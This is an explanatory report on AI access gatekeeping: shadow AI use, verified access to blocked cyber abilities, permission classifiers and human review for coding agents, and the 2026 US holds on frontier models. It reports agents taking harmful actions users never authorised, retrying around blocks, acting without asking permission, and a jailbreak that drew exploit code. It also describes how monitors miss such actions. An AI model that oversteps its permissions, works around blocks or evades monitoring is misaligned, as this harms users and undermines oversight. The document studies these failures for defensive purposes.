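Many employees now use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as "shadow AI". Surveys disagree widely about how many, and most of the sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* (Particle.news) reports a survey by 1Password, which makes password and access software. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports one sponsored by BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft. *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (Help Net Security) and *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (HRD) both report a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services.

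The other two sponsors are Cybernews, a security news site cited in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, and Resume Now, a careers site whose results appear in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | Use of unapproved AI tools | 27% |
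| Lenovo, December 2025 and January 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees at large organisations in 12 countries | Use of AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | 20–33% |
| BlackFog, published January 2026 | 2,000 employees in Britain and the US | Use of AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 workers in the US | Use of AI tools the employer has not approved | 59% |
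| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Use of personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |

Some of the disagreement is due to wording. A "personally sourced" tool may be one that the employer allows or has never thought about. In the Resume Now survey, 41% of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, so some of them may have had no rules on AI use.

Fortune (2025) reported an even higher figure from an MIT study, in which employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The 90% is a share of companies, so a company can count towards it even if most of its staff never use such tools. The study drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

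The motives are much the same as in the older security studies. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents in the BlackFog survey were willing to accept security risks to work faster or meet deadlines. According to MarketingProfs, 57% in the Cybernews survey said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used such tools themselves, including many who could change the rules.

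Offering an approved tool is an obvious remedy. Gupta, commenting on the BlackFog figures, argues that blocking a tool without a supported alternative moves the activity instead of ending it. In the same survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. That suggests an approved tool would help, but the figure measures opinion, not what people do once they have the tool. Having an approved tool may also not be enough if it is a poor one. In the 1Password survey, 73% said their employers encouraged experiments with AI, and 27% still used unapproved tools. Journal of Accountancy reports that approved tools commonly fall short of what employees need.

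A company could test whether an approved AI tool reduces the use of outside AI services by giving the tool to randomly chosen departments first and comparing their use of outside services with that of the other departments.

Offering an approved tool makes a company safer only if it reduces unapproved use by enough. Suppose an unapproved tool causes an average of $100 of harm per user each year, and an approved one causes $20 because the employer controls where the data goes. Under a ban, 40% of employees use unapproved tools, which costs $40 per employee. If the company then offers an approved tool and 80% of employees use it, that adds $16 per employee. Total harm falls only if unapproved use drops from 40% to below 24%. A smaller drop would not make the company safer, though the tool may still be worthwhile for the work it does.

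### Verified access to blocked abilities

AI companies now run their own exception processes for customers whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun blocking security researchers from tasks that had worked days earlier. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that check each request for dangerous cybersecurity content. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a defender who asked Claude Code about a worm targeting Claude Code. Claude Code refused and linked to Anthropic's policy and its Cyber Verification Program.

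The programme covers only part of what the classifiers block. Anthropic separates prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, from "dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove that it is real. It blocks both by default, but defenders can apply for exceptions only for dual-use work. According to Anthropic, everyone can still use the generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own software.

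Who qualifies depends partly on the type of account. Anthropic now has three tiers of access. Organisations that use its programming interface or its Enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can apply for the one called Defense Access. In April 2026, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic doesn't store their conversations. That left out some customers who take confidentiality very seriously. But without stored conversations, it would be much harder for Anthropic to audit how customers used an exception, and audits make generous access defensible in hospitals.

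Approved applicants can still be wrongly blocked. Anthropic (2026) told one approved applicant by email how to report a "false positive" if the classifiers still blocked permitted work.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added tiers for people who give more proof that they are defenders. In April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions.

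OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, the defensive work they plan and the workspace they will use. Customers may use the model only for internal security work, and may not resell access or build the model into products for others. A security company can therefore use it for its own defence but can't offer the same abilities to its clients. This makes misuse easier to trace, but it probably leaves out many small businesses that have no security staff to apply and depend on products from other companies.

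Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares such programmes to the checks banks run on customers. A bank learns what a customer normally does, looks into anything unusual and scrutinises risky customers more closely. Security researchers' work is unusual, so such a system is likely to flag them often. An independent researcher may also have no employer to vouch for them.

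How long approval takes matters as much as who qualifies. A computer can check an identity quickly, but someone may have to read an organisation's description of its work, and a defender can't wait a day during an attack. Break-glass access, which is granted immediately and audited later, would help with tasks such as explaining how malware behaves. It would be riskier for building a working attack, because the audit can't undo the attack.

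Biologists need similar exceptions, because a question about how a virus spreads can look the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. The possible harm is much greater than in most security work, which justifies a stricter check, but a slow check can also do great harm during an outbreak. Exceptions can also cover a whole model, as with the vetted partners given access to GPT-5.6.

Verification works by reducing the share of malicious people among those who get access. Suppose 1% of the people who want a blocked ability are malicious, and use the earlier figures of $100 in benefits from a harmless request and $50,000 in damage from a harmful one. If the gatekeeper can't tell them apart, it should refuse everyone, because 1% is above the 0.2% threshold. If verification rejects 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of legitimate ones, only about 0.06% of approved users are malicious, and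 the gatekeeper should let them in. The margin is fairly small, because the harmful share would return to the threshold if criminals took over about one in 700 verified accounts.

These figures also hold only if everyone applies. If half of legitimate users never apply, because they don't know about the programme or don't want to hand over their documents, the programme shuts out 55% of legitimate users while recording a refusal rate of only 10%.

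## How well do permission systems for AI agents tell harmful actions from harmless ones?

A coding agent can propose hundreds of commands in a day, too many for anyone to file an exception request for each. Because a permission system makes so many small decisions, researchers can count its mistakes much more easily than those of a drug regulator or an app store.

### Four ways to control an agent

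Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent reads some files, edits one and then proposes a shell command. Before the command runs, the software around the agent shows it to the user, who can allow it once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 15 agent systems and found that most ask about every command or outside call. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan first and the finished code later.

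Claude Code offers three alternatives to asking a person. The user can run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its commands from everything else. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. The user can also turn the prompts off, which takes no effort but gives no protection. The third alternative is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to allow an action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

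### Approval fatigue

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These high rates are weak evidence that users miss harmful commands, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of commands if 99% were harmless.

In one experiment, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

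Developers probably take more care with real projects than the testers did, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hope for this result. But even testers three times as attentive would have caught fewer than half as many dangerous commands as auto mode did.

Needless permission prompts waste reviewers' time and can also raise the rate at which they miss dangerous actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system can be less safe, because routine prompts use up attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause reviewer fatigue on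 purpose.

Even an attentive user may learn little from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should make clear whether the user could undo the action. It also warns against mistaking repeated approvals for growing trust, since people may be tired or in a hurry.

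### The error rates of auto mode

Anthropic tested auto mode's two checks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak confidential data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
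| With the slower second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the second check allows about 810 that the first would have blocked, but it also raises the miss rate for real dangerous actions by about ten percentage points.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 actions. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. For the rate of wrongful blocks, 40 in 10,000, the interval calculated the same way is 0.3% to 0.5%.

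However, the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

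The classifier is also designed to read only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the name.

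Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The changes cut the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

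In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a far larger share of dangerous actions. They attribute the higher miss rate to the different workload.

### Judging a command by its effects

The same command can be harmless in one project and harmful in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. The command runs instructions from a build file in the project, and those instructions could include deleting the source code. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

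The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys a file. Each has a "safe twin" with the same request and command, but the command runs harmless code. They also built a system called Caper, which runs the command in a sealed workspace, then gives a reviewing model a short report of what happened. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

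| What the reviewing model had to go on | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing the effects reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter standard usually reduces one and increases the other. The typical approval still took about three seconds, and the price per task rose only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

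Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, with another company's model as the classifier. This setup blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced the classifier, that share fell to 6.9%.

These tasks put the danger where auto mode doesn't check, so they exaggerate its weakness in ordinary work. On a broader set of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper can undo only what happens inside the sealed workspace, not an email or a payment, so it has to cut off the internet during the trial run. A malicious program might detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ended, and neither set of tasks included such an attack.

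### What a refusal costs an agent

If a long task needs 100 harmless actions and the classifier has a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 33%, assuming the errors are independent. If every block ended the session, auto mode would needlessly cut short a third of such tasks. But Anthropic says a wrongful block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something else.

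That depends on whether the agent has another way to do the task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that writes rules for each task before the agent starts and blocks any action that breaks them. On 108 long tasks involving software such as GitHub and Google Workspace, the agent resolved 84% of blocks within one retry, and each retry took about ten seconds. On short tasks, the agent took an allowed action after only 17 of 54 blocks, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. Most of these blocks stopped the action the user had asked for, such as changing a scheduled payment, so the agent had no alternative.

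Suppose a finished task is worth $100 and a retry costs 10 cents. If one wrongful block in ten leaves the agent with no way to finish, the average wrongful block costs about $10, nearly all of it from the unfinished tasks. Letting users quickly approve steps that have no alternative would therefore help much more than making retries faster.

Retries are also risky because an agent may find another way to do the same harm. Auto mode guards against this with an instruction not to work around blocks and a limit on repeated blocks.

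As with Apple's rejections, the number of blocks doesn't show how many were correct. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. One Gusto engineer said its blocks made sense, but still checks every action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure.

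### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, including emails and a trip to the airport. Seven went beyond the user's requests, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

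One group approved or refused each action. In another group, a model allowed routine actions and passed the rest to the user. The remaining participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the system asked |
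|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the user | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 40% | 67% |

The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions under the participants' own rules. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until they were prompted. They chose it even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without blocking anything the task required.

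The model in the middle row passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, so a person approved every one that went ahead.

Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many people would welcome such a call. Yan counted it as overreach because nobody had asked for it. The participants' earlier answers give clearer evidence of a problem. In 56 cases, a rule-writer received a prompt about an action they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

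The session took about 11 minutes and had no real consequences, so people might be more careful with their own money and messages. The difference between the users' rules and the model's screening was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing them took time, and the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

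### Whether models ask when they should

An agent could also decide when to ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students judged the same scenarios, and their majority view served as the standard. The results for five of the models show how much they differed.

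| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

These columns resemble a miss rate and a wrongful-denial rate, but the standard is shaky because the students agreed with one another only moderately.

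A good score can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But it gave different answers in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in an important detail, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently.

When the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, every model asked for permission less often than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had looked the most cautious, went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The reason is unclear, because the models now had to come up with the action themselves and the instructions never mentioned permission. But a company that tests an agent only by asking it to judge proposed actions could greatly overestimate how often it will check with its user.

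When a written rule determined the right choice, the three models Pochampally tested made that choice 97% to 100% of the time. Clear rules would therefore help a great deal, but most of Yan's participants avoided writing them.

### Admitting tools

Reviewing a whole tool before an agent may use it is harder in one respect, because the reviewer doesn't know what the agent will use it for. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested such a review on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools worked as described but also did something harmful, such as secretly copying documents to an outside server.

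The review adds evidence in layers: the tool's description, a record of its requests to the operating system, its effects in a trial run, and finally its source code. Ravindran and Deochake compared three reviewers, which could admit a tool fully, admit it with a warning or restrictions, or reject it. With all four layers of evidence, the results were:

| Reviewer | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted | Harmless tools fully admitted |
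|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| Language model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| Risk score | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 |

Without the source code, all three reviewers rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. Reading the code led them to reject one or two more malicious tools, but also two to five harmless ones. One of these harmless tools controls a computer's terminal. Its code showed that it could run other programs and capture the screen, which would be useful to an attacker but can also be a legitimate function of an administrative tool.

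In Wu and colleagues' experiment, more evidence reduced both kinds of error. This is probably because a trial run shows what a program did, while source code also shows what it could do, and many useful tools could do harm. But a trial run can miss harmful behavior that occurs only in situations the reviewer didn't test.

Eight harmless tools are far too few to estimate the wrongful-denial rate precisely, since two rejections out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 59%. Ravindran and Deochake also count a restricted tool as approved, although they acknowledge that restrictions make it harder to use. They didn't measure how much useful work the restricted tools could still do.

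### What these studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies estimates how common harmful actions are in ordinary use. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions started with ones that already looked suspicious, and the other researchers chose how many harmful cases to include. A company could audit a random sample of actions, including allowed ones, but it would need about 340 harmful actions to measure a 17% miss rate to within four percentage points. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, it would have to examine about 340,000 actions to find that many.

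Most of the published rates also give every mistake the same weight. Wrongly blocking an action may delay a spelling correction or an urgent repair, and a harmful action that the system allows may destroy a scratch file or a customer database.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions as risky or not, and they agreed only moderately. Two companies could run the same classifier on the same actions and calculate quite different error rates if one tolerates more risk than the other.

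It is also unclear how people's behaviour changes over months of use. Users who see few prompts may save their attention for the important ones, or they may stop checking the agent's work and give it riskier tasks. In the second case, total harm could grow even if the classifier's miss rate stayed the same.

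## What happened when the US government held back AI models in 2026?

Researchers can run a permission system on thousands of commands and count its mistakes, but the US government made only a handful of decisions about whole AI models in 2026. Each decision affected a huge number of people, and the government kept most of its reasons secret.

### From a limited release to an executive order

The first restriction that year came from a developer, Anthropic. In early April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As *Behold Mythos!* recounts, the company gave the model only to selected partners. Through Project Glasswing, these partners used it to secure important software, which gave defenders a head start over attackers.

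In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering a security review of AI models before release, which he compared to FDA drug approval (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The order President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much milder. It lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

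The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Formally, the United States therefore remained default-allow, and a developer could still release a model without the review.

### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, was only for Glasswing partners. Both the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

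Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the discovery as a grave danger and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called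 the flaws minor and already known, and complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

Anthropic later tested eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop that misuse, because an attacker could use another model. Anthropic also says this way around the safeguards didn't unlock abilities that weaker models lack, though such a bypass could have. The evidence points towards a wrongful denial, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which wanted the model restored.

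The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies then regained access. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

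By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) quickly, and supply staff and computing power for government tests.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Governments need a scale like this. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and a gatekeeper that refused any model with a known jailbreak would refuse nearly every model, including those that do far more good than harm.

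### Whether using a model is an export

The government's legal authority for the shutdown was uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately. Giving a foreigner a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, probably counts as an export. But Rozenshtein points out that people who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

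Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, while the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners instead. The government approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), and about 20 partners received it.

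No law required this, and GPT-5.6 hadn't reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was cooperating because it expected this to be the fastest way to get to a wider release, but that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's approval on July 8. The public got GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days later than planned.

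| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Glasswing partners | Public | Unreleased |
| June 12–26 | Suspended | Suspended | Unreleased |
| June 26–30 | Over 100 US organisations | Suspended | About 20 partners |
| July 1–8 | US organisations, with more to follow | Public | About 20 partners |
| From July 9 | US organisations, with more to follow | Public | Public |

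The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed to the government's request for that reason, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, which made a request from the same government hard to treat as optional.

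### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review framework. They finished by August 1, but the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers.

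Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass. It's harder to see why the deadlines, the appeals process or the list of decision-makers should be secret, and small developers can't prepare for a review without knowing its rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out.

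In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six leading developers. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The task force began work with a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days end in February 2027.

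### What the delays cost

No one has published a measurement of the losses caused by the delays. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that doesn't show how many used it in its first three days. Anthropic's older models also stayed online, so most users lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next-best model.

Suppose 10 million people would have used Fable 5 each day, each gaining 50 cents more than from the alternative. Eighteen days without it would then cost $90 million. If the danger was an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of that attack by at least 0.9 percentage points. If each user gained only 5 cents, a reduction of 0.09 points would be enough. The number of users and the gain per user are invented, but Anthropic could replace them with real figures by comparing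 how much work its customers completed before, during and after the shutdown.

An average also doesn't show how much the worst-affected customers lost. According to Rasser, Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

Security teams had a stronger complaint. An open letter quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the shutdown had "taken the best models away from defenders". Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those outside the US were still waiting for it on June 30. The order covered only the two newer models, so Mythos Preview may have been an adequate substitute. Nobody has counted the flaws defenders would have fixed in those two weeks if they had kept access.

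Some of the harm continued after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, though it gave no figure. Fable 5 had already launched with an unusually large "safety margin", meaning it blocks many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Blocked requests now go to the older Opus 4.8, so each mistake does fairly little harm, but over many months the total could exceed the harm from the shutdown itself.

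The shutdown may also have made developers less willing to cooperate. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an anonymous legal expert asked why developers would work with the government if they thought its tests were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. The June order depends on developers volunteering, so reviewers could have less information about the next dangerous model.

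### What the delays bought

The clearest benefit of the shutdown was the new classifier. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, government pressure may have produced the fix sooner, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* goes too far in arguing that the shutdown did not improve safety. However, the gain in safety was probably small, because by Anthropic's account the technique that the classifier stopped revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't. Anthropic could also have kept Fable 5 online, with closer monitoring, while it trained the classifier.

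Holding back a model can do more good when defenders have it and attackers don't. That was the case with Mythos Preview from April and with GPT-5.6 during its 13-day preview, but the June shutdown took the new models away from both groups.

Even a short head start can protect people who don't have access. If one approved company finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. But 20 partners can examine only so much software, and many organisations take longer than 13 days to install updates. To measure the benefit of the preview, OpenAI's partners could report how many serious flaws they fixed before July 9 and how many of those an attacker could have found with the public version.

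The extra tests of GPT-5.6 may also have uncovered problems, but the public has little way of knowing. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without those reviews, outsiders can't tell whether testers found anything dangerous during a delay.

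### How much testing the government can do

CAISI has about 30 staff and has received around $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. It has still completed more than 40 evaluations. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. That is less than the $90 million lost in the invented example above, so better testing could pay for itself by preventing one needless shutdown of that size a year.

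A small team can cause long delays even if each review is quick. Suppose a team reviews one model at a time and takes two weeks on average, so it can handle 26 a year. Under the same simple queue model used for app review, 20 submissions a year arriving at random times would wait an average of two months for a decision, including the review itself. With 24 submissions, the average would rise to six months. A voluntary 30-day limit would do little to shorten these waits if developers feel obliged to wait for the government's answer.

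It isn't clear how much CAISI contributed in June. The policy writer Dean Ball said it was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute, and the blogger thezvi repeats the claim in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true only if the order was partial or ended before those tests.

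### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

Rasser argues that if American models become unreliable, customers may switch to Chinese ones, which are often cheaper. IAPP describes calls abroad for more technological independence after the shutdown. Neither gives data on how many customers switched, and nobody seems to have published any.

During the shutdown, most Fable 5 users could switch to another Anthropic model or to GPT-5.5 more easily than to a Chinese model. The larger effect may come later, when foreign banks and ministries choose which models to build their systems on and have to consider the chance of another sudden shutdown as well as each model's quality. Services that sell access to many companies' models could look for this effect by comparing American models' share of foreign and domestic use before and after June 12. They would have to account for new releases, such as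 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 in late July.

Displacement can also undo the safety benefit. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna cited tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute in which Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks (Khanna 2026). He also wrote that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind the best American ones. If that is right, delaying an American model by a few weeks still gives defenders some time, but delaying it by six months could leave attackers with an equally good alternative that has fewer safeguards.

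### Should approval be mandatory?

The events of 2026 revived an older debate about an "FDA for AI". The Center for Data Innovation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute oppose mandatory approval, mainly because they think it would cause delays, make it harder for new companies to enter the market and be open to political abuse. Supporters include the think tank Third Way.

Reviews create barriers for small developers because much of the expense doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $5 million review adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. A high threshold can exempt small developers whose models aren't dangerous, but they need to know where the threshold is, and the current one depends on classified tests.

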